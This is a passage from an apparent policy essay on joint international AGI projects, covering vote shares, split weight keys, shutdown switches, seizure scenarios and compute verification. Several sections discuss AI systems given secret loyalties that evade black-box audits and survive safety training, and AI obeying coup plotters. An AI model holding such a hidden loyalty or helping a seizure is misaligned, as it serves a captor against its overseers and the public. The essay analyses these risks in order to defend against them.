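The bottom row would apply on the first day, because the project sells the last 23% in stages and unsold shares presumably carry no votes. The United States would start with a two-thirds majority and lose it only as other countries bought in. To keep that majority, the United States would need companies to hold at least 22 of the 23 points if the 10% carries votes, or at least 12 if it doesn't.

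The count of founders is therefore essential, and the draft treaty omits it. Two-thirds of the vote share is enough for any major decision, including amending the treaty, so a United States with 67.5% of the votes could rewrite the agreement alone. The treaty would need to include the count of founders and apply it to amendments too. It could also cap the American vote below two-thirds, as Intelsat's members eventually capped the American vote at 40%.

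Six of the nine founders must agree to a major decision, so any four can block it. To pass one, the Five Eyes countries would need at least one of the four chip-supply countries, and those four together could block any major decision the Five Eyes support.

How much this restrains the United States depends on how independent its allies are. It needs five of the other eight to agree. If each ally independently had a 20% chance of giving in to American pressure, the chance that at least five would do so is about 1%. That rises to 36% if each has a 50% chance of giving in, and to 81% if each has a 70% chance. Most of the eight rely on the United States for their defence and might well make the same choice in a crisis, so the rule could be much weaker than it appears.

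Some dangerous choices may never reach that vote. MacAskill's list of major decisions covers deployment but does not mention using a model inside the project, for example to speed up its research. It also does not cover security at the data centres. If these count as ordinary decisions, the United States could settle them alone and gradually weaken the safeguards without breaking a rule.

### Splitting the key

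MacAskill also wants the project to encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them requires two-thirds of the founders to act together. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. Each share is as large as the secret, so the practical approach is to encrypt the weights with a key, a long secret number, and split the key.

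The method works because two points determine a straight line but one point does not. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three founders should be able to recover it.

1. A computer picks a random slope, say 4, and forms the line *y* = 7 + 4*x*. The key is the value of *y* where *x* is 0.
2. It works out *y* for *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which gives 11, 15 and 19.
3. It divides each result by 11 and keeps only the remainders, 0, 4 and 8. These are the three founders' shares. It then deletes the key and the slope.
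4. When the first and third founders want the key, they compare their shares. The value rose by 8 over two steps, so the slope is 4. One step back from the first share is 0 − 4 = −4. Since only remainders after division by 11 matter, they add 11 and get 7.

Because the arithmetic uses remainders, a single share reveals nothing about the key. The first founder knows that the value at *x* = 1 is 0, but exactly one slope fits each possible key from 0 to 10, so all 11 keys remain equally likely.

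For nine founders and a threshold of six, the computer uses a curve instead of a line:

*y* = key + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

The five values of *a* are random. Any six shares determine the curve and reveal the key, while five shares reveal nothing about it. A real key would have dozens of digits. The founders would also have to generate it jointly, with each contributing random numbers and nobody seeing the whole key, because a computer that created the key alone could keep a copy.

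Unlocking the weights takes six of the nine founders' shares, so any four founders can keep them locked. If the United States left, any six of the remaining eight could still unlock the stored copies and run the model in their own data centres, which would preserve something like the balance that Acheson and Lilienthal wanted. A rule requiring all nine shares would let one founder lock out the rest. The United States may dislike the six-share threshold because 28 of the 84 possible groups of six founders do not include it and could unlock the weights without its share, although no major decision can pass without its votes.

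### Weights in use

Secret sharing protects a stored file, but a model has to be decrypted to run. The chips multiply a user's data by the weights, so every data centre that serves the model holds a working copy of the weights in memory. The weights are also in usable form throughout training. Once six founders approve a model's use, every country that hosts a working copy has the whole model in its territory. With half of the project's data centres, the United States could copy the weights without asking anyone for a share of the key.

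Encryption can partly protect the weights from the owner of the building. Some chips keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the processor, but the founders would have to trust the chip's designer, probably an American company, and a government that holds the chip has time to attack it. Engineers can also compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, but this is far too slow for frontier models.

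The project could also divide the running model, with a ninth of its layers in each founder's territory, so that no country held all the weights. Generating each token (a word or part of a word) would then require a pass through all nine countries. If that circuit were 30,000 kilometres of optical fibre, in which light travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, each pass would add 0.15 seconds, or two and a half minutes for a 1,000-token answer. That delay might be acceptable for research but not for conversation. Training a model this way would be much harder, because the sites would have to exchange far more data. A country that held most of the layers might also be able to retrain the missing ones.

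The threat of outside theft makes this problem worse. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that a company may be unable to protect its weights from a determined state without government help. But a government that guards the weights against foreign spies is also well placed to take them. Founders could post their own staff at each site, alongside the host's, so that the host would at least have to break with them openly to copy the weights.

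Even if the weights were perfectly protected, a country with the know-how could train a replacement. Acheson and Lilienthal's committee recognised that the American atomic monopoly rested on knowledge as well as plants. If the project hired an American developer, the United States could lose access to the weights and still have most of the people who knew how to train new ones. Splitting the weights would then delay the United States only by the length of a training run. The Atomic Development Authority was to recruit its staff from many countries, and an AI project would have the same reason to draw its researchers from across the founding states.

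The United States would also have more chips than an even split suggests. MacAskill's plan puts half of the project's compute there and half in other founding countries, but Abecassis and colleagues count almost 14 times as much AI compute in the United States as in the other G7 countries combined. A government that broke away could add the commercial data centres on its territory to its share of the project's. The even split would protect the other founders only if the project's data centres came to have far more compute than all others, or if somebody could also stop the commercial ones.

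### Shared shutdown

MacAskill's other safeguard against an American takeover is to give the leaders of all nine founding countries access to switches that turn off the project's data centres. If the United States seized the data centres after building AGI, another founder could shut them down.

If any single founder can shut the project down, mistakes and blackmail become a problem. If each of the nine founders has a 2% chance per year of stopping it by accident or in an unrelated dispute, the chance that at least one does is about 17% a year. If a shutdown needed four founders acting separately, the chance would be about one in 50,000. Four founders can also block decryption, so the same minority could do either. But four governments need time to agree, and a seizure might be over in an hour.

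A switch on American soil also has to keep working if Americans try to disconnect it. Bostrom's version, in which data centres stop unless enough governments keep sending signed messages, is harder to defeat than a switch that shuts them down only on command. Neither switch helps once someone has copied the weights to other machines.

MacAskill thinks the United States might refuse shared switches. His fallback, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, is for each founder to own a fixed fraction of the chips and be able to destroy its own if others break the agreement. The United States would find this easier to accept, partly because it is a weaker restraint. If the other founders destroyed all their chips, the project would have fewer chips, but the United States would own all of them. The threat is useful mainly for chips that other founders own inside the United States, since destroying those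 leaves less for the United States to seize. Founders with chips at home would do better to keep them running as a counterweight, as the atomic planners intended.

MacAskill's draft makes the whole treaty temporary. The members would agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This copies Intelsat, where the United States gave up its majority in the second round of negotiations. But its lead in satellites in the early 1970s gave it no way to dominate the countries it was negotiating with. If an AI lead compounds, the five years after AGI may be when the United States needs its partners least. The other founders should therefore settle the permanent terms, or at least a limit on the American vote, before the project approaches AGI.

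MacAskill tentatively favours an international project but has become more hesitant since he first wrote the plan. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to solve alignment. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly.

### One facility or an open laboratory

Other designs for joint development differ mainly in how much they centralise. Andrea Miotti's Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would run the world's only advanced AI facility, with a worldwide moratorium on training runs above a set amount of compute. *International AI Institutions*, a review of such proposals, explains that the consortium would share its breakthroughs only after showing they were safe. If the moratorium held, no outside company or country could gain a lead.

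But a single facility is the opposite of the atomic planners' idea of spreading out the plants. If the host country seized it, no one else would have a comparable system, because of the moratorium. MAGIC would have to divide its facility among several countries or adopt something like MacAskill's split weights. Otherwise, seizing the facility would be more valuable than having a lead is today.

A laboratory modelled on CERN has the opposite strengths. Members would pay for shared computers and publish what they found, and private developers would carry on as before. Philipp Slusallek, who heads a German AI research centre, proposes a laboratory whose collaborators freely share data and knowledge. Charlotte Stix would spread the work across a network of affiliated laboratories. A host that seized an open laboratory would gain little, because everyone else would already have its results.

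The laboratory would have to stay close to the frontier to reduce a leading company's payoff. The research group LAION proposed a shared facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips, which is less than a tenth of the American total that Abecassis and colleagues counted in 2025. At that size the laboratory could train useful models and check other people's claims, but it could not keep up with a leader whose advantage was compounding. The laboratory could also draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most capable systems, a risk that Ho and colleagues raise about their own proposal for a joint safety project.

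While leads stay short, an open laboratory is the safer choice, because it limits what a monopolist can charge without creating anything worth seizing. If a lead starts to help its holder pull further ahead, only a project on MacAskill's scale could keep frontier AI under joint control, but whoever captured that project would gain more than they could by capturing any single developer.

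## Keeping the joint body from becoming the prize

A joint project's managers, a faction of its members, or the government hosting its data centres might try to take it over. Pooling can raise *v*, the yield from sole control, for whoever succeeds, because the members would have stopped training their own frontier models.

### How few people a seizure might need

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, the plotters would no longer need people who might refuse orders, resign or warn others.

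Anyone plotting to seize the joint body would need its AI systems to obey them. The head of an institution might openly make its AI loyal to the person in charge instead of to the law. Somebody could also plant a secret loyalty, which the systems might pass on if they helped build their successors. And if only a few insiders could use the strongest systems for hacking or military planning, nobody outside could resist those insiders on equal terms.

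A joint project would be easier to capture in some ways if it had no competitors. Hadshar and Davidson argue in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a company with rivals has to sell its best systems to keep its customers, while a sole project could keep them to itself. Rival developers also employ many of the people best able to find a hidden loyalty in an AI system, and have a reason to expose it.

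A sole project could adopt rules requiring it to sell access and admit inspectors. But those rules would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so the project could drop them more easily than if it had rivals. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no convincing plan for stopping an extremely powerful project from ignoring its rules.

### One project or several

Separate projects have drawbacks too. In Gan's model, each developer races harder when there are more developers, provided that the number of developers does not change the industry's total danger at a given speed. Every extra project is also another target for thieves and another chance for someone to lose control of an AI system. Forethought thinks the racing problem may be smaller than it looks, because governments can regulate the companies. Competitors may also improve safety by scrutinising each other's systems.

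If the United States and its allies combined their chips, they might gain a longer lead over China and so have time to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the weights or blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause.

The risk of theft favours merging projects, while the risk of capture favours keeping them separate. Suppose five projects each have an independent 5% chance per year of having their weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 23%. A single merged project would be safer from theft even if it attracted enough extra attacks to double its own risk to 10%.

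However, someone who captures one of five equal projects still has four rivals. If each project is as likely to be captured as a merged one would be, keeping them separate makes it about five times as likely that at least one is captured. Separate projects are then safer only if the other four would contain a captured one more than 80% of the time. If a merged project were twice as tempting, and so twice as likely to be captured, the threshold would be 60%.

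Rivals could probably contain a captured project while leads are short, because they would have similar models. If one project's lead compounded, the others might be unable to stop whoever captured it, and keeping projects separate would give little protection. The world would then have one dominant project either way, and a joint one would at least have foreign members inside it.

Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought are very unsure, but their best guess is that merging would do more harm than good because it concentrates power. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thought that chance was much higher would worry more about racing and less about capture. Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that a merger is inevitable. For example, if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could both make money.

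In the simpler American debate over public ownership, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) objects to leaving such a dangerous technology with oligarchs, while R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control. Changing who owns a monopoly would not reduce the payoff to controlling it.

### Separating training from use

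Forethought suggests limiting a central project to training base models and testing their safety. Private companies would adapt these general models for particular uses and sell access to them. In one version, the project could also build AI agents for its own research but do nothing else, and more than five companies would compete to serve customers.

The project could then no longer charge customers monopoly prices or decide what they may use AI for. It would also have no large sales income to spend on politics. But it would still have the newest model before anyone else, and the research agents it kept could make that lead compound. It could also favour one company by giving that company new models early.

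Forethought proposes a rule for any leading developer that would make a joint body less of a prize. The leader would have to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. Effective compute accounts for better training methods as well as more chips. If it grows tenfold in a year, the models for sale will be about a year behind the best one. If AI speeds up research so much that the same growth takes four months, they will be about four months behind. The permitted gap in capability therefore stays roughly constant as progress accelerates. However, a project could evade the rule by training its best model in secret.

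Companies that hold the weights can also keep working if the project turns against them, unlike those that only send requests to the project's computers.

### Limits on what the project may do

Founders could forbid the project to lobby, buy advertising or invest in media companies, as Forethought suggests. Auditors could check its accounts for forbidden payments, but they would find it much harder to notice a manager using an unreleased model to plan a political campaign or break into an opponent's computers, because neither has to involve a payment.

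The founders could also give the project a narrower monopoly. Forethought's series on international projects proposes restricting only the most dangerous abilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and encouraging useful ones such as forecasting. Whoever captured the project would then face outsiders with strong AI tools of their own. Developers may not be able to separate these abilities, since a model that is good at programming and planning already has some of the skills needed for AI research.

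### Rules and audits for the models

MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought would let the founders set limits on how the project's models behave, for example by forbidding loyalty to any one country or person. If the project publishes the full rules, outsiders can compare them with what the models do. A model that follows such rules would refuse some of the same orders as a conscientious soldier or official.

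A captor with the weights can retrain the model to obey. The rules may also be unclear in a constitutional crisis, when they matter most, because two people may each claim to be the lawful president.

Hidden loyalties are harder to deal with. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that black-box tests of small models mostly missed a planted loyalty, even when the auditors knew whom it served. Checking the training data worked better. Auditors of a joint project should be able to inspect its training data as well as question its models. Each founder should be able to send its own auditors, because a founder that planted a loyalty would not want it found.

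Leaving adaptation to private companies would not solve this problem, because a loyalty in the base model could reach every product built on it. Hubinger and colleagues, whom Lamerton and Roger cite, found that hidden behaviour can survive safety training.

### Equal access within each country

A president with a much better AI system than the courts, the legislature or the opposition would have an advantage over all of them. Equal access would let judges and legislators use equally good AI to examine a surveillance programme, and let opposition parties find and repair weaknesses in their own computers. The American executive order of June 2026 does the opposite by letting the government have certain models up to 30 days early. If AI tripled the pace of research, a 30-day lead would equal three months of ordinary progress.

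Equal access fails if the executive can switch it off, so the other branches need their own servers or a supplier the executive does not control. Equal access also gives more people a chance to misuse the models. An opposition party with a strong hacking system, for example, might use it against the government. The members could reduce that danger by giving everyone the same tools for analysis and defence, and by requiring several branches to approve any use of the tools for attack.

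### Divided offices

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* sets out internal checks for a project run by the American government. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block new training runs or wider permissions for AI systems. One team would estimate the risks and another would manage them, so that nobody would assess their own work. Staff could raise objections through a channel that must resolve them, and a representative would speak for staff to keep them anonymous. The project would also plan how to respond to an internal power grab.

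Congress can take back what it has granted, so a joint body would need these powers in its treaty as well. The founders could also appoint people from different countries to run training, security and auditing, and rotate the posts every few years. A manager would then have less time to build a loyal following and could not direct the project's inspectors.

The division is weaker than it looks if one government can pressure all three officeholders. Rotation may leave permanent staff knowing far more than the people they report to, and it does not protect against a takeover completed within a single term.

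### Terms that expire

A coalition that writes the rules before AGI exists may regret them later. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) therefore recommends temporary terms with a fixed date for renegotiation. Until then, each country's voting power would stay the same, because if it depended on population, a country could gain control by using AI to create more citizens, perhaps digital ones.

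An expiry date keeps a bargain between unequal partners from becoming permanent by default, but the partners still have to negotiate a new one. According to Forethought's study of Intelsat, talks on Intelsat's permanent agreements began in 1969, four years before the agreements took effect. If talks under MacAskill's five-year limit took as long, they would have to begin within a year of AGI, while governments were still working out what it could do.

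How the parties behave in those talks would depend on what happens if the talks fail. If the old terms continue, any member that likes them can stall. If the project dissolves, the host keeps whatever is on its soil. The treaty could instead stop all new training at the deadline and give every founder a copy of the latest weights. The host would then have a good reason to settle, but the founders could agree to this only if they were willing to let each other run the model without supervision.

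### An order to hand over the system

Suppose a project that follows MacAskill's plan has half its data centres in the United States, and its licensed companies abroad hold recent model weights. American officials then arrive at the data centres and order the staff to give them the newest model.

The US government might rely on the Defense Production Act, which lets it compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests that the Act, read literally, may let the government reserve the necessary compute for its own project. Whether it could do so in practice is open to dispute, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

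| Safeguard | After an hour | After a week | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who refuse or raise the alarm | Can delay the handover | Little, once the host has replaced them | None inside the project |
| Rules built into the model | It may refuse to help | Weak, because officials can retrain it | None |
| Shutdown switches | Work if enough founders act before copying ends | Work only on machines the host has not altered | None |
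| Licensed companies abroad | Keep running their models | Keep running their models | Useful if they can keep up |
| Courts | Probably no ruling yet | May suspend the order | May overturn it, if the government obeys |
| Expiry date | None | None | May free the host from its promises |

Much depends on how the staff in the building respond in the first hour. Foreign staff could report what they saw, but nobody should count on American staff to refuse a government order. For example, Anthropic disabled its two newest models the same evening it received the government's order in June 2026.

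An alarm can travel quickly if the system for sending it is set up in advance. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes an American system for urgent intelligence, created in 1959, that cut the average warning time to the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year. That system reports to the president, who in this case gave the order, so a joint body would need an alarm that reached every founder at once.

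Copying the weights could still be faster. A connection of 100 gigabits per second would transfer 10 terabytes of weights in about 13 minutes. At one gigabit per second it would take about 22 hours, which might give the other founders time to use the shutdown switches. A data centre that sends out mostly text can work with a slow outgoing connection, but officials who held the building could replace the connection or carry out the storage drives.

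The case might be in court within a week. When President Truman seized most of the American steel industry in April 1952, a federal judge ruled against him after 21 days and the Supreme Court after 55. Truman gave the mills back, and the owners had lost little. A court could order the government to return the weights, but it could not be sure that the government had deleted every copy. Meanwhile, the licensed companies abroad would still serve their customers, including any American legislators or opposition parties that had arranged access through them.

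After a year, the result depends mainly on whether the other founders can keep up. Suppose the seized system triples the pace of American research, while the other founders, with a similar model but fewer chips, only double theirs. In that year the United States makes 36 months of ordinary progress and the others make 24, giving it a lead of 12 months. If AI speeds up research much less, the gap stays small and the seizure gives the United States little that its former partners lack. An American election might also remove the government that gave the order, but congressional elections come only every two years, so there may not be one in that time.

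## Verifying that no one is seeking sole control

The founders of a joint project could respond to a seizure much sooner if they noticed the preparations for it, such as an undeclared data centre or a shipment of chips that never arrived. Verification, or checking that the parties keep an agreement, largely determines *q* in the compliance condition, the chance of catching an attempt in time. States can already find large data centres by satellite and encourage insiders to report violations, but they cannot yet reliably check what another state's chips are computing, especially without learning its secrets.

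### What the parties need to know

A promise to share income is the easiest to check. Auditors need the accounts of the company and its subsidiaries, but they don't need to know what any chip is computing. A limit on training is much harder to check, because a government has to show that nobody in its territory is exceeding it.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rate several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them now and after five years of serious work. They consider pooled projects verifiable today, because members of a shared institution can normally see where its resources go. They consider rules about what data centres compute unverifiable today, but expect them to become verifiable within the five years. They expect agreements on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even then. Their ratings allow for unfavourable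 developments, such as developers learning to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

A developer's promise of access to its best model does more to lower the payoff to control than a promise of access to a particular model, but it is much harder to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these two promises. If a developer promises a particular model, users need evidence that the answers they receive come from it. If it promises its best model, they also need evidence that it isn't keeping a better one, so they have to know about every large model it has trained.

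| Design | What the other parties need to know | Can they find out today? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing income | The whole group's profits and what it has paid out | Yes, through ordinary audits |
| Sharing a particular model | That the answers come from that model | Partly, by testing the answers |
| Sharing the best model | That the developer has no better one | No |
| Joint project | Where its money, chips and staff go | Mostly |
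| Divided weights | That no host has kept a usable copy | No |
| Limit on training | That no data centre, declared or secret, exceeds it | Not reliably |

Divided weights are a problem for verification because a stolen copy can be useful on a fairly small number of chips. Power meters are too imprecise to detect use on that scale, and it may involve too few people for anyone to report it. Baker and colleagues think that safeguards inside the chips, or devices on the cables between them, might show that the weights had stayed encrypted.

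### Finding the chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a complete draft treaty, including verification rules, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, so their treaty would stop everyone from building it, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead an Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. A state that wanted only to prevent a monopoly might accept much looser limits, but it could use the same verification methods.

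The draft measures training by the total number of operations and bans new training runs above 10²⁴. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller ones need no permission. Developers also may not add more than 10²³ operations of training to an existing model. These limits are strict compared with the European Union's AI Act, which, as Gomes describes it, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities only above 10²⁵ operations.

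To enforce the limits, inspectors have to know where the chips are. The draft requires every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Governments would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

The figure of 16 comes from how long a training run takes:

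time = operations in the run / (number of chips × operations per chip per second)

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice. At that rate, sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The same calculation gives the time to reach 10²⁷, above which members of MacAskill's joint project would need approval.

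| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations | When Scher and colleagues expect to have registered groups this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 117 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | 320 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | Year 2 |

A limit of 10²⁷ is therefore much easier to check than a limit of 10²⁴. Inspectors would mainly have to find groups of more than 10,000 chips, which are hard to hide, while the lower limit requires them to find groups of 100 or fewer. The draft's deadline is also a weakness, because it gives governments 120 days to register everything, although Scher and colleagues expect the smallest groups to take two years.

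A register of AI chips would start from manufacturers' sales records, which nobody has yet combined for this purpose. It would show who owns how many chips and where, including some military customers, but nothing about the owners' AI models. New chips would be the easiest to track because production depends on a few companies. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, two or three companies dominate the memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China's own chip industry is a growing exception.

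Chips that have already been sold are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and a register built from sales records would miss many of them. The problem should shrink over time, since AI chips usually last only a few years, but better algorithms would let the remaining chips do more.

### Looking inside data centres

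An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home. A hundred thousand of them need 70 megawatts, plus power for cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with about 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become difficult below 100.

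Governments can already use satellites and electricity records to identify a suspicious building and then send inspectors inside. A visit reveals the type and number of chips and the layout of the site, which does modest harm to a commercial data centre but serious harm to an intelligence agency. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI facilities away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors have less reason to enter the sensitive sites.

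Under the draft treaty, a member that suspects a secret site can ask for a challenge inspection. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's approval, and each country can face up to 20 of these inspections a year. But the Council decides by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China, so either could refuse an inspection of itself. A better rule would exclude the suspected country from the vote, or treat its refusal as a breach. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand short-notice inspections that the host may not refuse. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no member has ever used this right, so its existence doesn't prove that governments would use a similar one for AI.

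### Checking what the chips compute

Inspectors in a data centre cannot see whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, they need evidence about the owner's models, code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal scheme as one that lets each side confirm the other is following the rules without exposing either side's most important secrets.

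One method that Baker and colleagues describe would work roughly as follows.

1. The owner declares every large job and keeps the code, the data and copies of the model from different stages of training.
2. Inspectors choose parts of the jobs at random and run them again on a small group of computers that both sides have checked and guarded. If the results match, the declarations are probably true.
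3. Power meters and other sensors show roughly how much computing the whole site has done. Inspectors compare this with the total for the declared jobs. If the two agree, there was little capacity left for anything else.

The guarded computers would report only whether the owner had complied, so the inspectors would not take away the model.

The sensors would have to be very precise to enforce a low limit. About 32 H100s running for a year can complete 10²⁴ operations. To rule out such a run in a data centre with 10,000 chips, inspectors would need to account for all but about 0.3% of the computing. A run of 10²⁷ operations in a year takes about 32,000 chips, nearly a third of those at a site with 100,000, so much less precise measurements would be enough.

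No one has yet built such a system for frontier data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) listed tamper-proof, privacy-preserving hardware among the work still to do, and in June 2026 Scher still said that checks on chip use needed significant research. Harack and colleagues think a few years of intense work would probably be enough. They propose narrow-purpose devices inside data centres and a separate data centre, checked by all sides, to analyse the results.

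Cruder methods could help until then. With 2025 algorithms, training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does. If inspectors connected the chips with slow cables, owners could keep serving customers but could not easily train large models. Inspectors would learn almost nothing about the owners' work. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the draft treaty would require the owner to turn them off. A government that depends on those chips may prefer the risk of an imperfect check to turning them off.

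Scher and colleagues concentrate on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence on their own. But Scher now expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Inspectors would then also have to check how people use existing models. Automated filters could search requests and answers for forbidden research, but the owner would have to prove to outsiders that the filters covered everything.

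### Safeguards built into the hardware

A chip could keep its own record of what it runs. Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with software that carries an approved digital signature. That software could log each job and sign the log, so inspectors would notice if anyone changed it later. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually give the smallest margin of error of any method. These features could also protect the owner's secrets, since the chip could report only whether a job met the rules.

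The main difficulty is trusting the manufacturer. China would have to trust that an American company had not hidden a weakness in its chips, and the United States would have the same concern about Chinese chips. Current chips are also too insecure to resist a determined state. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers that engineers would need two to five years to develop good safeguards against states that fear being caught, though weaker ones might be ready within months. Fitting safeguards to existing chips could take another one or two years, even if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

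Devices outside the chips avoid some of these problems. One example is a network tap, which copies the data passing between chips. Both sides could examine the tap before installing it. Some versions could work in existing data centres, but the strongest would require redesigned equipment. A tap copies a lot of confidential data, so each side would want to be certain that the other could not read it.

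Some safeguards could also stop chips from working. The draft treaty allows for a remote switch that the Executive Council could use to disable chips whose use it could not verify. Control of this switch would be extremely valuable, because whoever held it could shut down every rival's AI at once. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any such action. The members could divide the key to the switch among themselves, as MacAskill's founders would divide the key to their weights, so that no single member could use the switch to gain sole control.

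### Spies and whistleblowers

None of the devices can help with a data centre that inspectors do not know about. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying limits on research, and thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are probably the best ways to find them. Governments can already use both.

A whistleblower programme needs a confidential way to report, protection from punishment and perhaps a reward. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who exposed a state's secret AI project would face greater danger than someone who exposed a fraud, so the draft treaty also promises asylum for the whistleblower's family. Whistleblowers can limit what they reveal to the breach, while intelligence agencies collect far more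 and often cannot show their evidence to other members without exposing their sources.

The value of whistleblowers depends heavily on how many people know about a project. If each person involved has an independent 1% chance per year of reporting it, a project with 100 people has a 63% chance of exposure within a year, and one with 10 people has about a 10% chance. These figures are illustrative, and the true chances would be lower if a government chose only loyal staff. Automated research makes cheating harder to detect because a project that once needed hundreds of researchers might need only a few officials and technicians. Offers to move a whistleblower's family abroad would give the project's AI systems no reason to report it.

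### Researchers and their ideas

Limits on training have less effect if researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same chips. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that would bring superintelligence closer, including work on more efficient training methods. Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with such restrictions.

Few people could advance the frontier today. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, and they cite an Amazon research head who would trust fewer than 150 people with the money to develop a frontier model. Officials could interview these researchers and track where they worked. A well-known specialist who left a company and took no visible job would deserve attention. Governments have a gentler precedent in the International Science and Technology Center, which from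 1994 helped former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful work.

Interviews need no new technology, but a skilled liar may reveal nothing. Scher suggests treating lie detector results only as a reason to investigate further, because scientists have not shown the tests to be reliable. Tracking employment is easier and reveals less about a company's methods, but it intrudes on the lives of people who have done nothing wrong. A government could also use the records to persecute dissidents or recruit for its own secret project.

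Organisations that work near the forbidden subjects could accept closer checks. Resident auditors could read their research plans, and AI systems could search their code for new training methods and pass only suspicious findings to a person. The United States has set a precedent for permanent auditors by keeping resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant since 1978.

Research often needs little computing power. Scher cites Barnett (2025), which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that used fewer than eight H100s. The draft treaty would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need more chips to test them. Inspectors could watch for new methods in any training on the registered chips, which would at least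 stop a secret project from using the world's largest data centres to exploit its discoveries.

A ban would probably slow research even if inspectors missed some of it, because most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher guesses informally that research effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. If so, the remaining danger would come mainly from states that deliberately break the rules. These states can hide a small research group more easily than a large data centre.

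### What nuclear inspectors can measure

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has an advantage that AI inspectors would lack, because its inspectors can weigh what they are guarding. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines 24 of the agency's tools and possible AI versions of them. The operator of a nuclear site lists all its material by type, form, amount and location. The agency then checks the accounts with a simple calculation:

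missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a site starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20, sends out 30 and has 85 left. Five kilograms are missing. The agency uses eight kilograms as the threshold at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, so it would have a strong reason to investigate before the loss grew.

Inspectors could do the same calculation for chips, but not for model weights, because copying a model leaves the original in place and nothing goes missing. Physical traces are also less useful. Enriching uranium leaves tiny particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth, but a chip that has just finished a forbidden training run looks the same as one that has been running a chatbot.

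Nuclear inspectors had decades to build their system. The International Atomic Energy Agency now monitors more than 700 declared facilities and has over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place. AI inspectors could adopt cameras and seals fairly easily, but Krawec rates a compulsory inventory of AI hardware as having low feasibility for now, because no international body has the power to demand one. A public database of news, patents, company announcements and chip shipments is much more practical, since independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

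The most useful lesson from the International Atomic Energy Agency may be how it combines evidence. It compares what a state declares with its inspectors' findings and other information, including satellite images and tips from governments. Intelligence from member states helped it investigate undeclared nuclear work in Iran and North Korea. An AI body that relied only on declarations and visits to declared sites would have little chance of finding undeclared AI projects.

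### Combining imperfect checks

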